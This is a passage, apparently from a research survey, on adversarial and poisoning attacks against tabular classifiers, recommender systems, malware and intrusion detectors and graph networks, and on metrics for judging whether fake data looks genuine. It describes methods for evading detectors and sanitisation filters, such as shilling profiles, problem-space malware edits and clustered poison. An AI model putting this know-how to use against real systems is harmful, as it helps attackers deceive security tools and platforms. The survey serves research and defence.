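Real tables have many such rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) divides them into limits on which features an attacker can change, each feature's allowed range, and relations between features, such as the sum in the example. Its attack penalises broken rules during its search. According to the similarly titled *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), almost all earlier attacks on tables ignored relations between features. The victim may also internally calculate extra features unknown to the attacker, a difficulty that *TabularBench* (2024) emphasises.

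Rules about valid data can only reduce the attacker's options, so they never make the best attack stronger. *CaFA* (2025) notes that earlier researchers found few rows that both obeyed the rules and fooled the classifier, and concluded that such rules make classifiers more robust. A weak search could also explain why they found so few. One method they tried used a logic solver to change finished rows until they obeyed the rules, but the results were rarely both valid and effective. CaFA builds the rules into the attack and also tries to minimise the attacker's effort.

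An impossible row can score better than a valid one on the usual measures of closeness. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) used four measures to compare five attacks on four types of model and eleven datasets. Three of the measures are proximity, the distance from the original row; sparsity, the number of changed features; and sensitivity, the sum of the changes after dividing each by the feature's standard deviation. The impossible order with a total of 90 scores better on all three than the valid order with 75 for goods and 15 for delivery, because it changes only one column.

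The fourth measure, deviation, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together and so could expose a wrong sum. But if the total always equals the sum exactly, the covariance matrix has no inverse, and the formula needs one. An analyst can solve this problem by dropping the total column, but the measure can then no longer detect a wrong total.

He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, generate rows with a variational autoencoder (VAE). This type of autoencoder keeps its compressed codes close to a normal distribution. They prefer it to a GAN because a GAN has no explicit model of how probable each point is. The attack adds a change $\delta$ to a row's code and minimises

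$$\lambda\,\max\Big(0,\; f_y(\tilde x)-\max_{i\ne y} f_i(\tilde x)\Big)+\|\delta\|^2,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the reconstructed row, $f_i$ is the victim's score for class $i$, $y$ is the correct class and $\lambda$ is the weight on harm. The output always contains existing categories, such as a real type of job, but nothing in the objective enforces relations between columns.

The table compares this attack with PGD, which changes the features directly. It shows the percentage of rows that an undefended neural network misclassified and the percentage that counted as outliers.

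| Dataset | PGD, misclassified | PGD, outliers | VAE, misclassified | VAE, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes (Adult) | 95.8 | 78.2 | 51.0 | 16.5 |
| Phishing websites | 96.8 | 100 | 98.0 | 17.8 |
| German credit | 89.5 | 21.3 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Electricity prices | 62.6 | 0.0 | 80.2 | 3.0 |
| Pen-drawn digits | 85.4 | 0.5 | 90.8 | 5.5 |
| Forest types | 95.0 | 100 | 88.7 | 36.1 |

On the phishing data, the VAE attack was stronger than PGD and much less conspicuous. On the income data, it was only slightly more than half as strong as PGD. It failed on the German credit data, which has only 1,000 rows, too few to train the VAE well. Even without an attack, the VAE reconstructed only 74% of that dataset's categories correctly.

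The outlier test favours the VAE attack because it measures distance between the VAE's codes and doesn't check the finished row. PGD could also change each feature by up to half of its range, so a smaller limit might have produced fewer outliers. The test as printed compares the Mahalanobis distance with a threshold meant for its square. With codes of 16 numbers, this sets the cutoff for outliers at a distance of 26.3, when it should be 5.1. If the experiments used the printed formula, they missed many outliers.

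He and colleagues multiply the success rate by the share of rows that are not outliers, which gives 80.6% for the VAE attack on phishing websites and zero for PGD. This product may not equal the share of rows that fool the victim without being outliers. For example, if half of the rows fooled the victim and only those rows were outliers, the product would be 25%, even though no row met both conditions.

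### Ratings

Validity is much easier to achieve in a recommender system, which predicts how users would rate films or products. Almost any list of whole-star ratings and blanks could be a real user's history, so an attacker may only need to round the generator's output. In a shilling attack, fake users rate items so that the retrained system promotes or demotes a target item. The review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) explains that researchers turned to GANs because attacks optimised for harm were not designed to avoid detection.

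Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018), in *Adversarial Recommendation*, considered combining realism and harm in one weighted objective but chose a simpler two-step method. They first trained an image GAN on ratings from MovieLens, a public film dataset, arranging each user's ratings in a rectangle as if they were pixels. They then altered 64 generated users to lower the predicted ratings of chosen films. To find useful changes, the attacker repeatedly retrained a copy of the recommender with slightly different fake users. The attacker kept ratings within the permitted range between updates and rounded them to whole stars whenever measuring the effect.

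The attack displaced the top recommended film for 134 of 135 users. In a separate test, it removed the top film from the top ten for 53 of 55 users. Lowering a film's average predicted rating across everyone who had not rated it was harder. Of the 29 films tested, only six had their average fall by the intended one point, and another six had no drop at all.

To check realism, Christakopoulou and Banerjee compared how often fake and genuine users gave each rating to each film. The average difference was close to zero and stayed there in the attacks they plotted. But most users have not rated most films (about 94% of the entries in the smaller MovieLens dataset are blank), so the blanks alone ensure a small average difference.

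Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, start from real users instead. For each fake user on MovieLens, their attack, AUSH, copies 90 ratings from a genuine user, generates ratings for three popular films of the target's genre, and gives the target five stars. The GAN therefore produces only three of the 94 ratings. The generator and discriminator optimise

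$$\min_G\max_D\; V(D,G)+L_{\text{recon}}+L_{\text{shill}}.$$

The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{recon}}$ keeps the three ratings close to the copied user's opinion of those films. The shilling loss $L_{\text{shill}}$ pulls them towards five stars, so that the system associates the target with these films and recommends it to their fans. The objective has no fidelity weight and no victim model, so the generator gets no feedback on how much harm a profile does.

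The table shows the effect of adding 50 fake users to the 943 genuine ones, averaged over ordinary and rarely rated target films. The attacked recommender used an autoencoder and had no defence. The "average attack" gives each film copied into a fake user's profile a rating close to that film's average. The last column measures how far the fake ratings are from the genuine ones, film by film.

| Attack | Rise in target's predicted rating | Users with target in top ten (%) | Distance from genuine ratings |
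|---|---|---|---|
| AUSH | 1.50 | 16.8 | 0.012 |
| AUSH without discriminator | 1.50 | 18.5 | not reported |
| AUSH with discriminator only | 1.32 | 8.8 | not reported |
| Average attack | 1.24 | 10.7 | 0.055 |
| Random ratings | 0.90 | 9.1 | 0.057 |
| Image GAN | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.113 |

By the same formula, fake users who rated nothing would have a distance of about 0.126. The image GAN did only slightly better, although its Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.044 looks close to zero. AUSH's divergence was 0.002. Lin and colleagues conclude that an attack needs a GAN designed for recommender systems. However, they describe the image GAN as producing profiles directly from noise, so the comparison may omit Christakopoulou and Banerjee's second step, which made the profiles harmful.

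The discriminator made AUSH's camouflage more reliable but did not make the attack stronger. Lin and colleagues ran an unsupervised detector, which learns without labelled attacks, on profiles for ten targets. It found most of the older attacks' profiles but did worst against AUSH and a simpler version trained only on the reconstruction loss. Its results varied more from target to target against the simpler version, and in the worst case it found more of the fakes than it did with AUSH.

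Copying probably explains most of the resemblance, but two real users rarely give identical ratings to 90 films, so a search for matching accounts could find each fake together with the user it copied. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) describes a later attack by the same group. It still uses a discriminator and takes real profiles as templates, and its generator outputs whole-star ratings directly.

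### Programs and network traffic

Early GAN attacks in computer security reported near-perfect evasion, but they altered features instead of programs or traffic. Hu and Tan (2017) introduced MalGAN in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*. MalGAN represents a program by 160 zeros and ones, each recording whether the program calls a particular system function. The generator may change a 0 to a 1 but not the reverse, because removing a function could break the program. It trains against a surrogate model that learns to reproduce the victim's classifications. No discriminator compares the output with genuine programs, so the objective rewards resemblance to them only in the ways the victim checks.

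On test data, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, detected 95.4% of the original malicious programs and 0.2% of the altered versions. When the attacker and the defender trained on different programs, the rate for altered versions was 0.8%. Retraining the detector on MalGAN's output raised detection to 100%, but retraining MalGAN then reduced it to zero. Hu and Tan repeated this exchange ten times with the same result. All these rates are for altered feature lists, and Hu and Tan did not build and run the corresponding programs.

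In *IDSGAN*, Lin, Shi and Xue (2018) applied a similar method to records of network connections, each with 41 features. They held fixed the features they considered essential to each type of attack. For denial-of-service attacks, which overload a target, seven classifiers detected between 73% and 85% of the original records but less than 2% of the altered ones. When the researchers held twelve more features fixed, detection ranged from 0.6% to 71% and averaged 31%. The result therefore depended heavily on which features they assumed an attacker could change.

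Some of the features IDSGAN changed summarise the previous 100 connections. An attacker cannot set these features for one connection alone, because they depend on the others. IDSGAN alters each record separately, so its records could contradict one another. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test raw traffic and describe the work as an academic discussion.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give the general form of this criticism. Let $\varphi$ be the function that computes features from an object $z$, and let $x=\varphi(z)$. An attack on features finds a harmful change $\delta$. The attacker then needs a transformation $T$ of the object itself, which in practice gives

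$$\varphi(T(z)) = x+\delta+\eta.$$

The extra term $\eta$ contains side-effect features, which appear because the object has to remain valid. For example, a function call needs suitable inputs and supporting code, which add their own features. Suppose a classifier flags programs with scores above zero, and a program scores 2.0. A change that lowers the score by 2.5 would bring it to −0.5 and evade detection. If the supporting code adds 0.7, the real program scores 0.2 and the classifier still flags it.

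The attacker must also be able to carry out the transformation, which must preserve what the object does, look plausible to a human inspector, and survive routine processing such as the removal of unused code. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on real objects requires a successful attack on features, but that a successful attack on features does not guarantee one on real objects. It does guarantee one if the attacker can change every feature independently by any permitted amount, as with the pixels of an image. Feature experiments with correctly stated limits can therefore rule out an attack, but they cannot generally show that it would work.

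This criticism does not show that malware classifiers are safe. Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 Android apps to train and test a published classifier and a version hardened against attacks. They then modified malicious apps directly, and every variant their software completed without an error evaded the classifier. The modified apps still installed and started on an emulator. The attacker knew everything about the classifier and used material from genuine apps, not a GAN, to make the changes realistic. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) describes later GAN attacks that generate bytes for whole files and aim to keep the programs working.

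### Text

Turning features back into an object is also difficult for text. In the graph attacks described earlier, a fake paper was a list of numbers, but someone attacking a real citation network would have to upload words. *Intruding with Words* compares three ways of producing that text. The victim is a GNN trained on clean data, so these are evasion attacks.

The first method optimises an embedding, a list of continuous numbers a language model uses to represent a text, and then uses a second model to convert it into words. The attack adds HAO, the similarity reward, to keep embeddings closer to those of real text. On Cora, HAO raised the average cosine similarity between the intended embedding and that of the finished text from 0.14 to 0.67, but the text remained incoherent.

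The second method asks GPT-3.5 to write confusing papers, such as papers that mix several topics. The third uses a gradient-based search to choose a list of harmful words, then asks a language model to write a text that contains them. With the open model Llama 3, the attacker can also block unwanted words during generation. This works well against a victim that uses word features, because a text with exactly the right words has the intended features.

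The table shows the undefended GNN's accuracy on Cora, in per cent. The text attacks place the fake papers' links at random, while the figure for direct injection comes from the best of five strategies.

| Attack | Readable? | Victim uses embeddings | Victim uses word features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| Embeddings injected directly | no text | 31.1 | not tested |
| Embeddings converted to text | no | 66.7 | 84.9 |
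| Papers written by GPT-3.5 | yes | 83.1 | not tested |
| Chosen words, written up by Llama 3 | mostly | 78.2 | 48.3 |

The attack lost much of its strength when it had to produce real text. The word-based attack cut accuracy by 38 percentage points when the victim used the features the attacker expected, but by only nine when the victim used embeddings. An attacker who uploads a paper cannot control which representation the operator uses.

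A simple formula in *Intruding with Words* explains why readability competes with strength. Suppose a genuine paper uses $k$ words from the vocabulary and a fake one may use $m$. A defence removes links between papers whose cosine similarity is below $c$. To keep its link, the fake must share about $c\sqrt{mk}$ words with its target, which leaves

$$b = m-c\sqrt{mk}$$

for words typical of other topics. With $k=20$ and $c=0.5$, a fake with 20 words can include 10 harmful ones. A fake with 80 words can include 60, at the same similarity. A similarity check therefore gives little protection against long word lists, but it is hard to fit 80 prescribed words into a short, sensible abstract.

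In the experiments, the language models left out a larger share of the word list as it grew, and the attacks on Cora and Citeseer were strongest when the list covered about 10% of the vocabulary. Keeping the text on one of the dataset's own topics made it less suspicious but weakened the attack. The models used, GPT-3.5 and the small version of Llama 3, are old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer one would probably handle longer lists. It could not entirely remove the conflict between a strong attack and realistic text, since a text full of words from other topics is unusual.

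Language models can also help the defender. One model classified PubMed papers with 89.8% accuracy from their text alone, without being given examples. Fake neighbours cannot affect a classifier that uses only the text. On Cora, however, ignoring neighbours reduced accuracy to 67.9%, compared with 78.6% with genuine neighbours and 74.8% under attack.

None of these three text attacks uses a GAN. The search for harmful features makes them strong, and the language model makes them readable. GANs write text poorly because words are discrete. However, when a language model writes one paper at a time, nothing makes the batch match the genuine collection. The abstracts might all be fluent but share the same phrasing or length. A discriminator trained on the genuine collection could still help an attacker choose among the language model's drafts.

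## How can one tell whether adversarial data really resembles genuine data?

Researchers have judged camouflage with outlier filters, distance scores, plots and crowd workers, and these tests can give conflicting results on the same data. Tao and colleagues measured the camouflage of fake Amazon products in three ways. Adding HAO, the reward for resembling neighbours, to the PGD attack improved two of the measures and made the third more than five times worse.

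### Distance to the nearest genuine point

The closest attribute distance (CAD) is the distance from a fake node's features $x_i$ to those of the most similar genuine node:

$$\mathrm{CAD}_i=\min_{j\in V}\|x_i-x_j\|,$$

where $V$ is the set of genuine nodes. The average over all fake nodes needs a baseline, because genuine nodes also differ from one another. On ogbn-products, a genuine node lies an average of 0.73 from the nearest other genuine node. G-NIA's fake nodes averaged 23.4 without camouflage and 1.46 with CANA, which is still twice the genuine figure.

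CAD can reveal fakes that a simple range check misses. Tao and colleagues limited every feature of a fake node to between −20 and 20, well inside the genuine range of about −75 to 153. G-NIA's uncamouflaged nodes stayed within this limit but were 32 times as far from their nearest genuine node as genuine nodes are from each other.

A CAD below the baseline does not indicate better camouflage, because a fake that exactly copies a genuine node has a CAD of zero, and so does a batch of 20 identical copies. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures distance in both directions. The average distance from each generated image to the nearest genuine one measures fidelity, and the average distance from each genuine image to the nearest generated one measures coverage. Twenty copies of one genuine account would have perfect fidelity but poor coverage.

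Coverage also depends on batch size. When Vashist and colleagues used genuine photographs in place of generated ones, the coverage distance fell from 10.57 to 9.56 as the batch grew from 10,000 to 50,000. A fair baseline is therefore a genuine sample of the same size. Even together, the two distances can fail to reveal wrong proportions. In the earlier example of a generator that makes 80% personal accounts and 20% businesses, every genuine account could have a fake one nearby, but a defender who counted the two types would notice the excess of personal accounts.

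### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance, as researchers use it to judge generators, compares the means and spreads of two batches as if both were normally distributed. For a single feature with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$, it is

$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2.$$

If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among genuine accounts, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8 among fakes, the distance is $0.25+0.04=0.29$.

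Suppose that the genuine values follow the standard normal distribution, while every fake has the value −1 or 1 with equal probability. Both distributions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the Fréchet distance is zero. But a detector that flags the values −1 and 1 would catch every fake and practically no genuine account. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions is $\log 2$, its maximum.

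The same failure occurs with more features. *FLD+* (2024) gives the example of a mixture of four normal distributions that has the same mean and covariance as a single normal distribution. Vashist and colleagues use the corners of two different pentagons. These pentagons also get perfect scores on precision and recall, two popular measures that check whether each point in one set falls within a ball around some point in the other.

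For images, the standard version is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares features extracted by Inception, an image classifier. FID depends on the number of images as well as their quality. When Vashist and colleagues compared random samples of genuine ImageNet photographs with the full training set, the FID was 4.13 for 10,000 photographs but 0.85 for 50,000.

Small batches are a particular problem because the formula requires an estimate of how every pair of features varies together. Inception produces 2,048 features, and *MIND* (2026) notes that a sample no larger than the number of features cannot give a full estimate. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) proves that, for data on a standard scale with $d$ features, no method can reliably estimate the distance to within $\epsilon$ from fewer than $d/(128\epsilon^2)$ samples. This holds even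 if both distributions are normal and the genuine one is known exactly. For 2,048 features and an error of 0.1, the minimum is 1,600 samples. GAFNC added only 20 fake nodes to each graph, far too few for a reliable Fréchet distance unless each node is described by very few features.

### Three measures of the same fake nodes

Tao and colleagues adapted FID to graphs. They would ideally have measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between fake and genuine ego networks, but this requires the probability densities, which they did not know. Instead, they encoded each ego network as a list of numbers and calculated

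$$\mathrm{GraphFD}=\|\mu_r-\mu_m\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_m-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_m)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance for genuine nodes, $\mu_m$ and $\Sigma_m$ are those for fake nodes, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, this reduces to the simpler formula above. Tao and colleagues found that the encoded ego networks of genuine nodes were normally distributed, and assumed that those of well-camouflaged fakes were too.

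Their third measure, Smooth, is the average distance between a node's features and those of its neighbours. The table shows all three measures for ogbn-products, and lower values mean better camouflage. The last column gives the percentage of targets misclassified after filtering, averaged over five outlier detectors.

| Nodes | CAD | Smooth | GraphFD | Misclassified after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
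| Genuine | 0.73 | 0.96 | not reported | 25.3 |
| PGD | 3.21 | 3.70 | 316 | 37.1 |
| PGD with HAO | 2.52 | 2.84 | 1,712 | 32.2 |
| PGD with CANA | 2.30 | 2.81 | 124 | 43.0 |
| TDGIA | 3.52 | 4.32 | 791 | 43.2 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 10.87 | 12.11 | 7,391 | 27.7 |
| TDGIA with CANA | 1.50 | 2.49 | 62 | 47.8 |
| G-NIA | 23.44 | 24.36 | 26,750 | 22.7 |
| G-NIA with HAO | 9.63 | 10.51 | 5,067 | 27.3 |
| G-NIA with CANA | 1.46 | 2.06 | 100 | 56.4 |

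CANA improved every measure for every attack. HAO lowered CAD and Smooth for PGD's nodes but raised GraphFD from 316 to 1,712, possibly because the nodes moved closer to genuine ones but gathered in one region. Suppose half of the genuine values are −5 and half are 5. Fakes split evenly between −8 and 8 have a CAD of 3 and a Fréchet distance of 9. If all the fakes move to 7, CAD falls to 2, but the Fréchet distance rises to 74. GraphFD also accounts for links and uses encoded features, so other explanations are possible.

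In this case GraphFD matched the filtering results better, because HAO reduced PGD's misclassification rate after filtering. On the citation graph ogbn-arxiv, CAD matched them better. HAO cut PGD's CAD by three quarters but its GraphFD by only 6%, and the misclassification rate after filtering rose from 30.6% to 52.5%. This rate depends on the attack's strength as well as its camouflage, so it cannot be used to determine which measure is more accurate.

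CANA reduced G-NIA's GraphFD by 99.6% on ogbn-products, 99.4% on the Reddit graph and 31% on ogbn-arxiv, according to the figures in Tao and colleagues' table, but their text gives reductions of 99.8%, 64.7% and 19.0%. They omit a genuine baseline for GraphFD because a clean graph has no fake nodes, but they could have compared two random halves of the genuine nodes. Without a baseline, it is hard to say whether a GraphFD of 100 is small.

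### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does not assume that the data are normally distributed. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that scores the similarity of two points, to compare similarity within each batch with similarity across batches:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are genuine points and $y$ and $y'$ are generated ones. With the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, the squared discrepancy between the standard normal distribution and the fakes at −1 and 1 is about 0.04, so MMD detects the difference that the Fréchet distance missed.

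The result depends on the kernel, however. The kernel $(1+xy)^2$ compares only the averages of $x$ and $x^2$, so it gives zero again. Making the first kernel ten times as wide also brings the result close to zero, because it then scores nearly all pairs as similar. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) describes a version for images that applies a polynomial kernel to Inception features. This version needs fewer samples than FID but relies on the kernel measuring similarity well.

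### A newly trained classifier

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, train a classifier to learn the differences between genuine and generated data. They mix equal numbers of genuine and generated examples, train the classifier on part of the mixture, and measure how accurately it tells the two apart in the rest. If the two distributions are identical, the accuracy should be close to 50%. With 200 test examples, chance alone would then push accuracy above 56% less than one time in twenty.

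High accuracy is evidence that the adversarial and genuine data differ, but low accuracy might only mean that the classifier is weak or the test set is small. If a classifier's true accuracy is 55%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a test at the 5% significance level a 41% chance of detecting the difference with 200 test examples and a 94% chance with 1,000. A true accuracy of 55% also implies a total variation distance of at least 0.10 between the two distributions, and it is a lower limit on the accuracy of the best possible detector.

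Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied the test to GANs that generated bedrooms and faces. Classifiers that examined the pixels directly could tell generated images from real ones almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns. They then switched to features from a network trained on natural photographs, so that the test would respond to how natural the images looked. That makes sense for judging image quality, but the pixel test is more relevant to camouflage because a defender can use the checkerboard patterns too.

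### Why fooling the GAN's own discriminator proves little

A GAN's discriminator has limited capacity. Suppose that, for the fakes at −1 and 1, the discriminator applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of $x$, $x^2$ and a constant. Since $x$ and $x^2$ have the same averages in the fake and genuine distributions, it minimises its training loss by giving every account a probability of one half. It therefore cannot distinguish the fakes from genuine accounts, even though they are trivial to detect by other means.

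*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves that a discriminator can miss large differences between generated and genuine data. Suppose a generator produces only examples from a memorised random list of genuine data. If the list has roughly $p/\epsilon^2$ entries, ignoring logarithmic factors, no discriminator with $p$ parameters can distinguish the generator's output from the full distribution with an advantage of more than about $\epsilon$. For continuous data, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two would still be at its maximum. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size. A larger discriminator could detect more differences but would need more data to learn them reliably, a trade-off that *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) analyses.

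The generator was trained against the discriminator, so it has learned to remove the flaws that this discriminator detects, but it may have kept others. Lopez-Paz and Oquab add that the discriminator may have overfitted to particular flaws in the generator's output. They therefore recommend a new discriminator, trained and tested on data that was not used to train the GAN.

Any measure becomes less informative once a generator trains on it. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators directly to reduce FID. One reached 0.72, better than the 1.68 scored by genuine photographs held out from training, but the researchers note that images from generators with such scores remain clearly distinguishable from photographs. Vashist and colleagues later tested a generator before and after this kind of training. Its FID improved from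 1.65 to 0.39, while nearest-neighbour distances worsened in both directions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the retrained generator made each image in one step and the original used 99.

A fair camouflage test would keep the trained generator fixed, create new fakes, and train a new detector on some of them. The detector should then be tested on fakes and genuine data it has not seen. Its design should differ from the discriminator's, and it should have all the information a defender would have, such as links, timing and labels. Tao and colleagues did not train their five outlier detectors on labelled fakes, although they had enough fake nodes to train a detector on some parts of the graph and test it on others.

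A real defender may have no labelled fakes, so this test shows what a defender could do after catching some or by running a published attack. The result also depends on whether the generator or the detector trained last, so an evaluation should state which did. In Hu and Tan's malware experiments, the side that had retrained last won.

### What a fixed detector's verdict means

Many studies report how many fakes an existing detector flags but not its false-positive rate, as with COPOD's result for GAFNC. A very low detection rate can itself reveal an attack, because a batch may contain too few outliers even if each item in it looks normal. Muñoz-González and colleagues' filter, for example, rejected a smaller share of poisoned digits than of genuine ones. If a batch of 400 genuine digits should contain about 20 outliers, the chance of it containing eight or fewer is less than one in a hundred.

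How the detector's designers tested it also matters. Researchers often test graph detectors on artificial anomalies, which they add to an ordinary graph by a standard procedure. For some nodes, they pick 50 random nodes and copy the features of the one with the most distant features. They link other nodes into groups of 15, connecting every node in a group to every other. *Unsupervised Graph Outlier Detection* (2022) found that this leaves obvious traces. For example, a node in such a group has at least 14 links, compared with an average of four in the Cora dataset. The copied features also tend to have a large norm, or overall magnitude.

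Perosino, Di Chiara and Seba (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Resampling for Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection* that, on the standard test graphs, ranking nodes by norm alone detected those with copied features 13 to 25 times as well as a random ranking. These nodes would have a CAD of zero because their features come from genuine nodes, but they are detectable as a group because the recipe selects unusual features to copy.

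Perosino and colleagues then varied the number of candidates on nine graphs. With 50 candidates, two detectors based on decision trees scored 11.4 and 12.6 out of 100, compared with about 2.4 for a random ranking. With one candidate, which meant the features came from a random node, both scored less than 3. The norm no longer helped identify the anomalies, and the detectors had little other information to use. Removing the trace also made the anomalies harder to detect in general, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

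A detector may therefore do well on such benchmarks mainly by flagging nodes with large feature norms and many links. If it misses a GAN's fake nodes, the reason may only be that those nodes have ordinary feature norms and numbers of links. *Three Revisits to Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2024) uses a weighted sum of these two quantities as a baseline. The same baseline would be a good first check on fake nodes, since it requires no training and could expose a crude attack.

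### What people can judge

Human judgement has almost the opposite weaknesses. People can recognise a badly drawn digit or an incoherent abstract, but they overlook faint pixel patterns and cannot inspect 1,433 word features for every paper in a graph. They also usually see only one or two examples at a time, so they would not notice that a batch contains too many of one kind. But human judgement is often the only way to tell what a generated image shows.

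Resemblance matters because measured attack strength depends on the correct label. If a generated digit lies between a 3 and a 5, classifying it as a 5 may not be an error. Suppose an attacker generates 100 images intended as 3s and the victim model classifies 60 of them as 5s, an apparent success rate of 60%. If people read 35 of those 60 as 3s and 17 as 5s, and cannot agree on the other eight, the attack has only 35 clear successes, and the victim classified 17 images correctly.

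A majority vote among five people, which Song and colleagues used, removes the worst cases but still accepts an image when the vote is three to two. If three people label an image a 3 and two label it a 5, a victim model that gives those digits probabilities of 60% and 40% matches the human judgments. An evaluation should therefore report how strongly people agreed and compare this with their agreement on genuine images, which can also be ambiguous. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that some real pictures in Fashion-MNIST are hard to tell apart as sneakers or ankle boots.

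In a poisoning attack, the victim's errors are real even if the poisoned images are ambiguous, because researchers usually measure the damage on genuine test images with known labels. The poisoned labels, however, may not be false, since an honest annotator could easily label one ambiguous digit as a 5. But if annotators would choose 5 only half of the time, the chance that 20 such digits all receive this label is about one in a million. A detector that examines images and labels together could use this evidence, even if no single example looks suspicious.

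Node injection largely avoids the problem because the targets are existing nodes whose labels researchers already know.

### What an adequate evaluation would report

Comparing two attacks at a single setting of the fidelity weight cannot establish which is better, because the stronger attack may also be easier to detect. An evaluation should vary the weight and plot attack strength against the detection rate, so that readers can compare attacks that are equally easy to detect. Tao and colleagues report four settings for one attack on one graph, but they plot strength against GraphFD instead of a detection rate. Each point on the curve should average over several generators, as in Muñoz-González and colleagues' experiments, and use a detector retrained for that setting.

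The curve also needs a realistic false-positive rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are fake, and a detector flags 60% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine accounts. It then flags 60 fakes and 495 genuine accounts. An operator who suspended every flagged account would suspend about eight genuine accounts for each fake, so a 60% detection rate would be a weak defence at that false-positive rate.

Tests on groups can reverse this conclusion. Suppose a new classifier labels 55% of single accounts correctly, and its errors are independent and equally common for fake and genuine accounts. A majority vote then labels about 68% of groups of 21 accounts correctly, and about 84% of groups of 101. This assumes that each group is entirely fake or entirely genuine, so an evaluation should also test mixed groups.

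A group test should also look for relations between accounts that a classifier cannot detect when it examines one account at a time. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes a simple check for repeated images, which is to draw a sample, find the 20 or so most similar pairs, and inspect them for duplicates. If a generator has only 10,000 equally likely outputs, a sample of 120 will contain an exact duplicate more often than not. Running the same check on 120 genuine examples shows how many near-duplicates to expect without an attack.

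## Which defences still work when poisoned or adversarial data looks genuine?

A filter that misses some camouflaged fakes is still useful if those fakes are too mild to change the model much. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) showed how to calculate the most harm that poisoned data can do after passing a given filter.

### How much harm can pass a filter

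They studied linear classifiers that choose between two classes. The attacker knows the genuine training data and adds poisoned points, with $\epsilon$ poisoned points for each genuine one. The defender discards every point outside a permitted region $F$ and trains on the rest. For any model $\theta$,

$$\text{test loss after the attack}\;\lesssim\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{genuine}}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y),$$

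where $n$ is the number of genuine points and $\ell$ is the loss on one point. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so that total cannot exceed the total for any other model $\theta$. Each poisoned point adds at most the highest loss that $\theta$ has anywhere in $F$. Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.03 on genuine data and never more than 0.2 within the region. Poison equal to 30% of the genuine data then cannot push the loss above $0.03+0.3\times0.2=0.09$, whether a GAN or anything else produced it.

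The bound is approximate. It assumes that training and test losses are similar, that discarding a few genuine outliers hardly changes the model, and that training finds the best possible model. Nobody can guarantee the last assumption for neural networks such as those pGAN attacks.

Steinhardt and colleagues combined two filters. One removes points far from their class average, and the other does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class averages. They first gave the filters the true averages, which a real defender would not know. With 30% poison, no attack they tried raised the error above 4% on two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. The calculated upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%. The strongest attack's points did little harm even though they all passed the filters.

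On IMDB, a collection of reviews labelled positive or negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the same filters. The reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to the label, which gives an attacker many more ways to craft poison that passes the filters.

A real defender must estimate the averages from data that includes the poison. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift these estimates until the filters accepted points far outside the original region. Error then reached 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. With no more than 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both tasks as resilient.

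### Attacks designed to pass common filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters that each removed 5% of every class. Two were the filters based on class averages. Of the other three, one removed points far from their nearest neighbours, one removed points that a model trained on all the data fitted badly, and one removed points outside the few directions in which the data varies most. Whichever filter the defender used, 3% poison raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a collection of spam and ordinary email, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The error rose from 1% to 8% on dogs and fish, and barely changed on 1s and 7s.

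The attacks placed their poison in a few tight clusters, so each poisoned point had close neighbours. To pass the loss filter, two of the attacks first chose a bad model that still fitted the genuine data fairly well, then looked for points that this model would fit and that would pull training towards it. After training, the poison had a low loss because it had already corrupted the model. A filter trained only on trusted data would avoid this problem. A defender with a large trusted set could simply train the model on it, but Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small set is enough for the filter.

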